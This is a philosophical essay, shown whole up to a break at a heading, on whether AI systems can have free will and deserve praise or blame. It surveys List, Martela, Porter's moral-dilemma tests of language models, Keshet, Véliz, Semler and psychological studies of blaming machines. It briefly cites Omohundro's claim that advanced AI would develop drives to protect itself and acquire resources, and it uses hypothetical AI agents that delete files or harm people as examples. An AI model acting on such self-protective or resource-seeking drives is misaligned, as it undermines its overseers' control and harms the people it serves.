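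Critics of the first condition say that a language model only produces likely words and gives inconsistent answers to different users, so it has no stable beliefs. In reply, List argues that an accurate internal map of the world would help a model predict words, so training might produce one as a by-product. He cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably tracked places and dates. He thinks that whether a given model has beliefs is largely an empirical question.

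List sets two conditions for control. When he raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention controls the movement if he would not have raised his arm without that intention and would have raised it in similar circumstances with the same intention. The exact state of his brain explains the movement less well, because many slightly different brain states would have produced the same vote. An AI system would have control if its goals explained its actions better than its individual calculations did.

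One objection to these conditions is that they are too easy to meet. Even a chess program seems to choose, since it considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. List denies that the program has free will, because people can explain it equally well, without mentioning choice, as a rule that assigns a next position to each position on the board.

In the first version of his paper, List required that treating a system as an agent be "explanatorily indispensable". He later required only that it give a better explanation than the alternatives. The change helps him with the objection that a model would lose its free will if engineers learned to explain its calculations without mentioning its goals, which would be strange. Under the later test, the model could keep its free will, because an explanation in terms of its goals could still be the better one. Similarly, people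 could still explain votes by what the voters wanted even if the science of the brain were complete.

### Alternatives at the level of the agent

A computer program seems to have no alternatives, because its exact state determines what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the system.

Suppose an AI agent has to free up space on a disk and is considering whether to delete an old file. At the lowest level, its state consists of billions of exact numbers. At the level of agency, its state is that it wants more space and believes nobody uses the file. Many low-level states fit this second description, because users can phrase the same request in countless ways. Suppose that one of these states, A, always leads the agent to delete the file, and another, B, always leads it to keep the file. The exact state then allows only one outcome, but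 what the agent wants and believes is compatible with both. List holds that free will requires alternatives at the level of agency, and that it doesn't matter whether the lower level is deterministic. The same reasoning implies that people with deterministic brains have alternatives.

The mathematics is sound, but it is less clear that it gives anyone the alternatives that matter for blame. If we know only that someone has thrown a die hard, it could land on any of its six faces, even if its exact motion determines the result. List would say that the die has no choices because it is not an agent. That is reasonable, but it means his account relies mainly on agency and control to distinguish people from dice. His account of alternatives adds that they are possible relative to a description that leaves things out.

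Incompatibilists will object that the agent was in state A and could not have been in state B instead. This is easy to demonstrate with AI. If an engineer saves the agent's exact state and switches off the random draw, she can run the same step a thousand times and, apart from small hardware irregularities, the agent will delete the file every time. List can answer that "could have done otherwise" is a phrase about agents, and that people never describe agents so exactly. That seems right about how people talk. But when Kurt says he couldn't help stealing the lunch, he wants to know whether he could have refrained as he actually was, and learning that someone with the same beliefs and desires might have refrained would not answer his question.

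List's alternatives therefore resemble the general abilities that Vihvelin and Fara attribute to Jones, and they will not persuade anyone who thinks blame requires an open future.

### Voyager and an imaginary drone

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, went further than List and concluded that existing AI agents have functional free will. He meant that people can understand and predict what such an agent does only by assuming that it makes choices.

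One of Martela's two examples is Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play the computer game *Minecraft*. Earlier agents broke a given task into smaller ones by following the game's recipes. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that instead keeps proposing new tasks for itself as it explores. In a desert, for example, it may decide to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. Martela's other example is a fictional killer drone called Spitenik, with abilities like those of present-day unmanned aircraft. He argued that both meet List's three conditions, since they set goals, choose between plans and revise them according to what happens. According to The Debrief, he examined only these two but thought his conclusion applied broadly to AI agents built on language models.

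Voyager is a fair example of the first condition, because its current task is often the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Someone who knows that it is trying to make an iron pickaxe can predict that it will look for iron. But its developers gave it the general aim of exploring and never left it free to question that aim, which makes it rather like Courtenage's robot with an abstract design. The drone adds little to the argument, because Martela could give it whatever abilities his conditions require. It is useful for showing what a machine with free will might be like, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

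In an interview with ZME Science for *Does AI have free will?*, Martela compared the drone to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner should have trained it earlier or kept it away from children. Similarly, he thinks people can blame the drone while its developer keeps the main responsibility. If so, functional free will does not close Sparrow's gap, because blaming a dog mostly means correcting it, and nobody thinks a dog can answer for a death as a pilot could.

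*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites evidence that people attribute free will to robots only if they think the robots are conscious. List answers that consciousness is a separate matter. His definition of free will is meant to be useful and need not match everything people associate with the term.

### Four language models and a moral dilemma

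If responsibility depends on responding to reasons, it should be possible to test for that ability. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) tested four language models, using a setting that removes random variation from their answers. She asked each model to imagine a self-driving car that must either hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger, rate each outcome from −100 to +100, and choose one. Porter then made the passenger the model's own mother, raised the number of pedestrians until the model changed its decision, and added friends who put pressure on it. Finally, she asked the model to look for inconsistencies in its decisions and say whether it would change any of them.

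All four models sacrificed the passenger when it was a stranger, but hit the two pedestrians when it was their "mother". The table shows the number of pedestrians at which each model agreed to sacrifice its mother, and how it later assessed its decisions.

| | ChatGPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1-preview | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians needed | 8 | 20 | 3 | 5 |
| Pedestrians needed with friends pleading | 10 | 500 | 5 | 30 |
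| Disagreed with an earlier decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proposed a change to its principles | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Porter took this as strong evidence that the models respond to reasons and have a limited form of free will. The answers did change in an intelligible way, with more deaths given more weight. But under Porter's test, the hypothesis would fail if the decisions stayed the same whatever she told the models, and a program that generates text from its input would rarely fail that test. A harder test would also change details that should not matter, such as the colour of the car or the order of the options, and check that the decision stayed the same.

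The ratings are also hard to take seriously as values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the death of two pedestrians at +20, on the desirable side of the scale, when the scenario put its mother in the car. Two models gave ratings below −100, which the scale did not allow. Porter reports that all the models experienced discomfort at their inconsistencies, but her evidence is that they wrote about discomfort after she asked them to reflect on any such conflict.

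Porter admits that the study covered few dilemmas and few models. A larger study with the same design would not solve a more basic problem, that a model's stated reasons may have had nothing to do with its decision. A language model has no mother, and it may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. Theories such as Fischer and Ravizza's require that the process behind an action respond to reasons, but Porter's results are about what the models wrote.

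### Why sampling gives variety without control

Porter deliberately removed the random draw. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the draw has nothing to do with choice. In ordinary use, it can still look like the open future that incompatibilists want.

Before the draw, the model gives each possible next word a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

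p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of word i, the sum runs over all possible words, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the agent with the full disk is about to write either "keep" or "delete", and "keep" scores 0.85 higher. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "keep" is about 70 per cent. At 0.5 it rises to about 85 per cent, and at 2 it falls to about 60. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches certainty.

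The software then generates a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "keep" if the number is below 0.7 and "delete" otherwise. If the number is 0.65 in one run and 0.75 in another, the agent keeps the file in the first and deletes it in the second, even though the weights, request and probabilities are identical. Nothing about the model explains the difference. The number comes from a generator, usually a deterministic program, that has no connection with the file or its owner. Replacing the generator with a truly random physical source would make the outcome undetermined, but would not give the model any more control over it.

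Critics of libertarianism make the same complaint about people. If Kurt could have gone either way with exactly the same thoughts and desires, it seems to be luck that he stole the lunch. A libertarian may answer that Kurt's own reasons would have caused either decision. Someone could say the same about the model, because its scores made both words possible. But then the scores connect the action with the model, and the draw adds nothing to that connection.

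Any control would also have to lie in the scores. If the user mentions that the file is the only copy of her thesis, the probability of "delete" may fall from 30 per cent to almost nothing. The model is then sensitive to a reason for keeping the file, and it would be just as sensitive without the random draw.

Chance can still be useful to an agent that can control how much of it to use. In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) includes access to unpredictability and the ability to tune it among the capacities behind human free will. A person stuck on a problem may let her mind wander, then concentrate again when she has an idea. An engineer or user usually sets a language model's temperature, and the model does not adjust it to suit the problem. Some systems, however, write several draft answers, which vary by chance, and then select one. Whether that selection is a choice depends on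 how the system makes it.

### Whether anything else in the model could choose

Keshet denies that selecting among drafts is a choice either. His wider argument is as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
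4. Language models have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

To explain step 2, Keshet compares a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the temperature is really 15°C, the thermometer is only faulty, because its reading has meaning for the people who use it but not for the thermometer. He argues that language models are like the thermometer because they learn statistical patterns among words, and their words have only the meaning people give them.

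Keshet's reasons for step 4 are weaker than his point about sampling. He says that models do not draw samples of their own during training, which is true of the first stage but not of the later rounds, in which many models learn from answers they have written themselves. The fact that a model computes probabilities also does not rule out its having beliefs, any more than the firing of neurons rules out a person's having them. Keshet's reply to this sort of objection is that treating a system *as if* it had beliefs does not make them meaningful to the system. That is true, but it shows only that List's evidence is inconclusive, not that models lack such beliefs.

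Keshet also observes that a model may write that people ought to keep promises and later write a defence of breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. Porter's models identified their inconsistencies when asked, but two of the four proposed no change to their principles, and the other two may only have written what usually follows such a question. If a model is committed to a principle, the commitment ought to show in what it does later, when nobody is asking about its principles.

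Keshet's argument does not require alternative possibilities. He says that free will does not depend on indeterminism and that his view is consistent with compatibilism. His disagreement with List is therefore mostly about intentional agency.

### Verschure's six capacities

In two papers of 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*, the neuroscientist Paul Verschure proposes a way to investigate such disagreements. As The Brighter Side of News reports, he thinks a choice that is really one's own draws on six capacities, and he calls the combination Responsible Autonomy. Take someone who is late for work and finds a wallet on the pavement:

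- **Active decoupling:** she can picture the owner discovering the loss, though the owner is nowhere in sight.
- **Endogenous drive:** she has needs of her own, such as getting to work on time.
- **Leeway:** several courses of action are available for her to consider, such as leaving the wallet or taking it to a shop.
- **Normative self-governance:** she lets a rule about other people's property affect her decision.
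- **Diachronic integrity:** the decision fits commitments that she keeps over time.
- **Experiential ownership:** she has a sense of having started and controlled the action.

Leeway is the closest of these to an alternative possibility, but it concerns which options the agent considers in deciding. A deterministic system could have leeway in this sense if it really compared several options, and a system that used a random draw could lack it.

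Verschure's proposed tests are meant to identify the process behind a decision. If an AI system never helps to forge a signature, the tests should show whether the system weighs the request against a rule or a filter blocks the answer. Researchers would find the part of the system that seems to do the weighing, change it, and check whether the decisions change as they predicted. Disabling a part that generates options, for example, should leave the system with fewer options. Porter's study lacked this kind of evidence. The tests require access to the inside of the system, so researchers who have only a public interface may be unable to determine whether it has a given capacity.

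Most of the experiments have not been done yet, so the proposal does not yet yield a verdict on existing AI systems. Verschure also leaves open whether a system that passed every test would be legally responsible for what it did.

### What depends on alternatives

If List is right, determinism is no reason to excuse an AI system, and some systems may already have the free will that responsibility requires. But free will alone would not make them responsible. List says that a responsible agent also needs the capacity for moral thought, which he thinks animals arguably lack even though they have free will. Sparrow's aircraft might likewise have been free not to bomb the soldiers, yet not be responsible for bombing them because it lacked that capacity.

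List could be wrong because AI systems may not be intentional agents, as Keshet thinks, in which case they are not responsible whether or not they have alternatives. List could also be wrong if AI systems are agents but their alternatives exist only relative to an incomplete description, and PAP requires more than that. A deterministic AI system would then never be responsible for anything. But if determinism is true, people would not be responsible either, so this objection gives no reason to treat machines differently from people unless human choices are undetermined in a way that a random number generator cannot imitate.

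If PAP is false, the dispute about alternatives matters much less. AI systems provide ordinary examples of Frankfurt's case. Suppose a company installs a filter that would replace any offer to forge a signature with a polite refusal. A user asks for a forged signature, and the model refuses without any help. The system could only have sent the user a refusal. If a model can ever deserve credit for refusing, it deserves as much here as it would have without the filter, because the filter played no part.

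How the refusal came about would matter instead. This is easier to investigate in a model than in Jones, because researchers can restore the model's exact state and change one reason at a time. They might tell it that the signature is the user's own, or that the forged document would get somebody out of prison, and see whether the answer changes when it should. A model could pass such tests even with the random draw switched off, so that each request had only one possible answer. It would then have something like the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza describe, though they also require that the agent has taken responsibility for the process behind its actions.

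## Whether a machine is a fit object of praise and blame

On accounts like Hume's and Strawson's, an agent is responsible only if it is a fit object of feelings such as resentment and gratitude. Philosophers who start from these accounts disagree about whether any machine could be. Hume thought that feelings about objects never amount to moral blame, and few people would disagree with him about printers. A man may swear at a jammed printer, or even hit it, without thinking it has wronged him. An AI agent that deletes somebody's thesis, explains why, apologises and helps to restore it is a harder case.

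### Starting from human practices

List and Keshet first set out what a responsible agent needs and then asked whether AI systems have it. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, started instead with "human attitudes and interactions within the moral community" and asked which of the ways people hold one another responsible could also work on machines. Whether there is a responsibility gap then depends partly on whom or what people choose to hold responsible.

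Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that Tigard relied on Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. Suppose an AI system that screens job applications keeps rejecting people who took time off to care for a relative. It could be responsible in the sense of attributability if this tendency is part of something like a character. It could be answerable if it makes judgments that others can ask it to justify. It could be accountable only if it is capable of regard for the applicants. Tigard held that a machine with any one of these features can be responsible in the matching sense, so a system with no regard for anyone might still be responsible in one or both of the first two senses.

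Tigard also considered sanctions. People fine companies even though a company is unlikely to show the remorse they would expect of a person, and a machine that learns could learn from disapproval. He admitted that this might fail with a machine more intelligent than the people correcting it, and that it falls short of the responsibility people attribute to one another. He also admitted that philosophers like Wallace will find it unsatisfying, because an account that justifies blame by its effects may not distinguish wrongdoers from anyone else whose behaviour could be improved.

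That last concession is important because people also correct dogs. If holding a machine responsible only means correcting it, hardly anyone will object, but correction is not much like blame. Tigard's more interesting claim is that machines could be responsible in one of Shoemaker's senses. Whether they could depends on facts about the machine, because people cannot give a screening system a character by choosing to criticise it.

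### Sensitivity to approval and disapproval

Gogoshin goes further than Tigard. She argues that some robots could be morally responsible by the same standard that people actually apply to each other, because the standard is lower than philosophers think. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of the practices of praise and blame.
2. What makes someone a fitting target is the capacity that these practices detect and encourage.
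3. People cannot observe each other's reasons, so their praise and blame follow behaviour. Praise and blame also shape behaviour, by making it pleasant to follow moral norms and painful to break them.
4. So the capacity in question is only the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require.
5. A robot could have this capacity.
6. So a robot could be morally responsible.

In Gogoshin's example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, and he may keep his promise next time. But breaking the promise was wrong whether or not his friend ever found out why he did it. The resentment gave the man a second reason to keep promises, to avoid being resented, and he may never act on the moral reason. Gogoshin calls acting on the moral reason itself moral autonomy. She thinks praise and blame do little to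 produce it and can even distract people from it. A person needs only to be sensitive to approval and disapproval for praise and blame to shape their behavior.

People have to feel the sting of disapproval to learn moral norms, but a robot could follow the norms because engineers designed it to. It could also have a learning system that treats people's negative reactions as a signal to behave differently. It does need to reliably meet the moral expectations that go with its role, and Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether they can build such a robot. She denies that its programming would count against it, citing Susan Wolf's view that someone incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for being kind. Anyone who rejects the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) should agree with her on this point.

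Step 3 is the weakest. People have to infer motives from behaviour, but it doesn't follow that they respond only to behaviour. A doctor infers an infection from a high temperature, but she wants to cure the infection. When a man treads on a woman's hand, she stops resenting him if she learns that he slipped, although his foot did the same thing either way. Such excuses would make little sense if people blamed each other only for their behaviour.

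Gogoshin's standard also gives strange results for people. She holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them, so a man who cheats everyone he meets would be less responsible than a man who cheats once. Most people would say the man who cheats everyone is worse.

Gogoshin also asks how a robot could be responsible if people saw no point in blaming it. Part of her answer is that being blameworthy differs from being an appropriate target of blame. The two do differ, since a man who neglects his brother may deserve blame even when a stranger has no business blaming him. But the brother can still blame him. If it would never be appropriate for anyone to blame a robot, it is hard to see what calling it responsible adds to calling it reliable.

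She concedes that this answer does not address another problem, which is that blaming robots might create a "blame vacuum" because they cannot feel guilt or be forgiven. She suggests that social institutions could give people harmed by a robot the redress they cannot get by blaming it, as she thinks institutions should when a human wrongdoer cannot make amends. She admits that the vacuum could still cause serious problems unless society first agrees on what robots should be used for.

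### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that donate to charity, keep promises and betray their friends, all without feeling anything. She thinks algorithms are already something like this, since they make decisions that help and harm people but feel nothing about them. Her argument that neither zombies nor algorithms can be responsible depends on sentience, by which she means the capacity to feel pleasure and pain:

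1. A responsible agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Something is a reason for an agent only if it matters to her.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not responsible for anything.

Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. Véliz says that the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Or suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie moves but has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave. Véliz calls her view Humean because Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. She says that an algorithm's values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each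 one counts.

Véliz also doubts that an algorithm could imitate moral judgment very well, because its rules would only approximate morality. A rule against making people cry would forbid vaccinating children, and if programmers added an exception for vaccines, another case they had not foreseen would come up. This is a good objection to hand-written rules, but it has less force against a language model, which acquires its dispositions by training and may handle the vaccination correctly without any rule about crying. Véliz also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But a user who mentions that a file is the only copy of her thesis may well change what a model does with it. Véliz could reply that the model treats her remark as one more instruction. The dispute is then about steps 2 and 3, and flexible behaviour will not resolve it.

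In *AI Subjectivity Without Embodiment* (*Dia-Noesis*, 2026), Wu and Hu argue more directly from Hume's view of the mind as a succession of perceptions. They accept that an AI system imitates the way perceptions follow one another, but deny that it has the bodily experience and passions that make up a human subject. They conclude that the people involved are responsible, not the machines. But even if a machine cannot be responsible because it has no passions, it doesn't follow that some person is, since there may be nobody to blame, as Matthias argued.

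### Whether the target of blame has to feel

Véliz argues that a being without feelings cannot care about anything and therefore cannot understand why hurting people is wrong. Most adults can feel, care and understand, but a person can have some of these capacities without the others. People do not blame a toddler who bites his sister. He has strong feelings and may be very fond of her, but he does not yet understand what people are asking of him when they tell him not to bite. People do blame a selfish man, who feels and understands but does not care enough about anyone else.

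A sentiment-based account does not by itself require the target of blame to feel anything, because the feeling belongs to the person who blames. It requires only that the target have whatever the feeling responds to. Someone who thinks the target must also be able to feel has to give a further reason, as Russell did when he argued that people without moral feelings are bad at noticing moral reasons.

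Human cases can't fully test this condition, because every human agent has felt something. The nearest cases are the few people born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them steps off a woman's foot because she tells him it hurts, he seems to be responding to the reason she gave. Véliz could agree, since she says a person need not have felt every kind of pain to understand pain, so long as he has some idea of what pleasure and pain are like. Someone who has never felt physical pain may still have felt lonely or embarrassed.

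Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, asks why a little experience should make so much difference. Ordinary sadness does not teach a person what depression is like, and a depressed friend might object to the claim that it does. People who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally, and people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though nobody knows what its pain is like. Semler thinks this understanding comes from what people know about others, not from what they have felt themselves. A being without feelings could know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is wrong.

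Semler's examples show that a person can understand a harm without having had the same feeling. But everyone in them has felt something, so they leave open whether someone who had never felt anything could understand it, and Semler concedes that no existing being understands morality without being conscious. Her examples still cast doubt on Véliz's step 3. If that step is true, someone needs to explain how a small amount of unrelated pain helps a person understand what a refugee has lost.

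### Whether it has to understand

The case for requiring understanding is stronger. Toddlers and dogs feel pain, and some are affectionate, but they cannot grasp a moral demand, so people don't hold them accountable. Wallace's theory explains this well.

Semler describes understanding by a set of abilities that she takes from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose an AI agent that manages a clinic's appointments moves a sick patient down the list because another patient has complained loudly. It would understand why this was wrong if it could, among other things:

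- follow somebody else's explanation of why it was wrong
- give an explanation in its own words
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as one in which the other patient is a friend of the director

None of these mentions feelings. For language models, the third is the best evidence, but only if it shows in how the agent actually arranges appointments. Models can write good explanations of almost anything, and Porter's experiments left unclear whether such explanations had anything to do with the models' decisions.

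Psychopaths seem to be evidence that understanding requires feeling, because they can explain moral rules but apparently don't see why the rules matter. Véliz uses them as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They are a difficult case for her because they can feel pleasure and pain, but she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

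Semler discusses a related argument about empathy by the philosopher Elisa Aaltola. Aaltola says that psychopaths are good at working out what other people feel but do not share those feelings, while autistic people share others' feelings but have more difficulty working out what they are. Autistic people are moral agents, so Aaltola concludes that moral agency depends on sharing feelings. Semler replies that psychopaths might be moral agents who behave badly, and that if they are not moral agents, the reason may be that they are also poor at governing their own behaviour. Because of this other deficit, psychopaths do not show whether an agent that lacked only the ability to share feelings could be a moral agent.

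### Whether it has to care

On Strawson's account, resentment and gratitude respond to the will that an action shows. This suggests another argument against blaming machines, which does not depend on whether they understand anything:

1. An action deserves resentment or gratitude only if it shows ill will or good will.
2. An agent that cares about nobody has no good will toward anyone and no wish to hurt anyone.
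3. AI systems care about nobody.
4. So nothing they do deserves resentment or gratitude.

Véliz argues that people blame each other for bad intentions or neglect, while algorithms feel neither ill will nor contempt. She adds that algorithms "could not have acted otherwise", but if Frankfurt was right about Jones, this inability would not excuse them.

The difficulty is in step 1, because Strawson also counted indifference among the things people resent. People blame a selfish man for not caring about others, even though he does not want to hurt anyone, so a lack of concern is not an excuse.

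Defenders of the argument need to explain why a machine that cares about nobody is not simply indifferent. A falling branch has no concern for the man it hits, yet nobody would call it indifferent to him. One explanation is that only a being that could have cared can be indifferent. This exempts branches and present-day machines, and also psychopaths if they are unable to care about others. Another explanation is that an indifferent agent puts something else first, which a branch cannot do because it has no aims. A selfish man puts his own comfort first, and a psychopath who tortures for fun puts his own amusement before his victim's pain.

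The second explanation fits the way victims think. A woman robbed by a psychopath resents him because he wanted her money and did not mind what he did to her, and she may not ask whether he could have minded. On this view, even a machine that cared about no one could show indifference to people if it had aims of its own and pursued them knowing that this would harm others. Véliz would object that a being without feelings cannot really have aims of its own. Whether language models have motives stable enough to count is a separate question that depends on evidence about the models.

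A person can deserve resentment for indifference, which she shows by ignoring someone's interests in favour of something else. To show good will and deserve gratitude, she has to act for the other person's sake. It may therefore be easier for a machine to deserve resentment than gratitude.

### Whether functional states could stand in for feelings

Semler suggests that desires need not involve feelings. A teacher who wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard usually feels nothing in particular about it. One popular theory defines a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. If that is right, a machine could want a stranger to be well, because it could have a state that leads it to help him whenever it believes he needs help.

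A similar account of guilt is possible. Guilt would have to be a state that arises when a system recognises that it has hurt somebody, makes it try to repair the damage, and makes it less likely to do the same thing again. Researchers could look for such a state with the kind of test Verschure proposes, by weakening the state and checking whether the repairs stop. Writing "I am so sorry" would not be evidence of guilt, because a model can produce those words for many other reasons.

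Véliz considers a version of this idea from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would develop "drives", for example to protect themselves and to acquire resources. Véliz thinks the word is misleading because human drives move people by how they feel, whereas a machine with a drive only does what its design leads it to do. The warning about the word is fair, but Véliz assumes that a desire needs a feeling behind it, and the teacher's desire for a marker suggests that some do not.

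Hume's account gives some support to each side of the dispute over whether consciousness is required. He thought a fit object of hatred must be able to think and be conscious, so he would probably have rejected an unfelt state as a substitute for guilt, even if it did everything guilt does. But he also wrote in the *Treatise* that some passions, including benevolence, are so calm that people know them more by their effects than by how they feel. If spectators approve of calm benevolence as much as they do of the more emotional kind, they seem to approve mainly of what it leads people to do. A present-day Humean could therefore depart from Hume and drop the requirement of consciousness without changing much else.

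Functional states are clearly not enough for some purposes. When a victim wants an offender to feel sorry, she usually wants him to find it painful to think about what he did. A machine with functional guilt would really be disposed to make amends, so it would not be pretending, but it would not suffer. Véliz makes the same point about punishment when she says locking a robot in a cell would be mere staging. Semler concedes that defenders of theories that give emotion a central place, like Strawson's and Shoemaker's, may not accept her argument. They have the best grounds for resisting it where accountability involves guilt and forgiveness, but weaker grounds for denying that a machine could be open to criticism for its judgments, since answerability does not obviously require anyone to suffer.

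Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that no internal state, felt or functional, could make a language model accountable. On his view, accountability is a position in a practice. People who hold it can challenge one another's claims and impose sanctions, and they bear the consequences when others stop trusting them. People judge a model's outputs, but the model does not judge anyone in return and has nothing at stake. Better behaviour could not change this, because the position is not an ability that a test could detect.

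Fenoglio starts from human practices, as Tigard did, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position. If they could, people would need grounds for deciding which machines should have it, and would presumably consider what each machine could understand and do, so the abilities Fenoglio sets aside would matter.

### Whether people blame AI systems

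Véliz wrote that people feel no moral outrage at algorithms and would not think to punish one. Psychologists have tested related claims by describing a harm and asking people who was to blame.

For *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States and kept the answers of the 513 who passed their checks. Participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Either rain diluted the fertiliser, or no rain came and many people suffered serious harm to their health. Each participant read one of the twelve resulting versions.

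Participants rated how wrong the action was on a scale from 1 to 7. Stuart and Kneer reported each effect as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on ratings of wrongness |
|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution | 0.189 |
| Whether people suffered harm | 0.018 |
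| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 (not significant) |

Knowing about the pollution also made about as much difference for the robot as for the human. Stuart and Kneer had expected people to judge the human most harshly and the robot least harshly. A later summary of the study describes participants' ratings of how much blame Jarvis deserved as relatively similar for the three kinds of agent.

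However, the story made the robot easy to blame. It called the robot "he", said that he made his own decisions and, in half the versions, stated that he knew about the pollution. So the experiment suggests that people will judge a robot much like a human if they accept that it knew what it was doing, but it doesn't show that they would accept this about a real machine.

Other studies have found smaller or mixed effects. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes one in which an "advanced robot" received less blame than an AI in a human body, but still close to the middle of the scale. It also reports that people think AI systems have a moderate capacity for thought and action but very little for experience. Respondents to one survey placed AI and robots further from the centre of moral concern than apple trees and murderers. If people blame machines that they think can hardly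 feel, they do not seem to treat feeling as a condition of blame, though this evidence is indirect because it combines the results of different studies.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people judged an AI system and its human user after both had contributed to a bad outcome. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause, more to blame, and better able to foresee the outcome. The average foreseeability ratings were 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user, a difference of 0.69 standard deviations. Participants also thought the outcome would have been less likely without the AI (an average rating of 16.1) than without the user (38.3), a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Because the AI and the user did different things in the story, the AI may have received more blame because of its actions rather than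 the fact that it is an AI.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a copy of a woman's voice made from her TikTok videos. They divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI system itself. At first, 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting.

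Some of the fault had to move because the percentages had to add up to 100. More interestingly, participants did not always shift the AI's whole share to the company, although it had deployed the system. They had also learned a legal test of fault based on carelessness, causation and foreseeability, so their answers are better evidence of where they thought legal fault belonged than of resentment.

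Nguyen and colleagues also cite work by Lima and colleagues, who found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. Earlier results on self-driving cars conflict. Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. Another team found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. So people do blame AI systems, but how much depends heavily on the scenario and on who else they could blame.

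### From feeling blame to deserving it

No survey can prove by itself that an AI system is to blame for anything. European courts, for example, once tried pigs for killing children. If everyone in the town agreed that the pig was guilty, this would show how people felt, but not that the pig deserved to hang.

Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken when they blame machines. They think such blame would still matter, because a widespread habit of blaming machines would eventually take on moral and legal significance, and because engineers need to know how people will react to what they build. They add that "the court of public opinion" often decides who is blameworthy. Public opinion does decide reputations, but it can condemn people unjustly, and it might also be wrong about a robot.

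Hume and Wallace would distinguish felt blame from deserved blame in different ways. For Hume, no fact beyond people's feelings could make those feelings right. But he thought people should correct their first feelings by judging from a general point of view. The feelings also depend on beliefs about a person's motives, and those beliefs can be false. A man who resents a robot because he thinks it wanted to hurt him is mistaken if it wanted nothing.

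A Humean experiment would therefore take longer than the ones psychologists have run. Researchers would teach people how the system works, make sure they had nothing to gain or lose, and ask again whether they blamed it. If their blame faded, it would probably have been like anger at a printer. If it lasted, that would be evidence, on Hume's theory, that the system is a fit object of blame. The shift of fault in the mock trials looks more like a feeling that needs correcting, since neither the victim nor the user had done anything new between the two rounds.

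For Wallace, even feelings that survived this correction would not be enough to justify blame, because blame must also be fair. Its fairness depends on whether the agent can grasp moral reasons and control its behaviour by them, so researchers would have to study the machine rather than the people judging it. A machine with both powers could fairly be held to moral demands even if many people found it hard to resent, but blaming a machine that lacked them would be unfair however strongly people felt.

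Wallace's test is better for accountability, because someone who faces a sanction can reasonably ask whether it is fair, and learning that well-informed people still resent her does not answer her question. Hume's test is better for judging what an agent is like, where nothing need follow except approval or disapproval. But Hume's test also depends on facts about the machine. Suppose a robot was so lifelike that people still resented it after learning exactly how it worked. A Humean would still have to find out whether it had any motives for them to resent, and he could not learn this by asking those people.

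## Whether trained dispositions are settled motives

A Humean who wants to know whether an AI system is to blame has to find out whether its conduct came from a motive and, on the usual reading of Hume, a settled one. People assume that other people have settled motives, but whether AI systems have them is an open empirical question. Researchers have collected a good deal of evidence about it since 2025.

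### What would count as evidence

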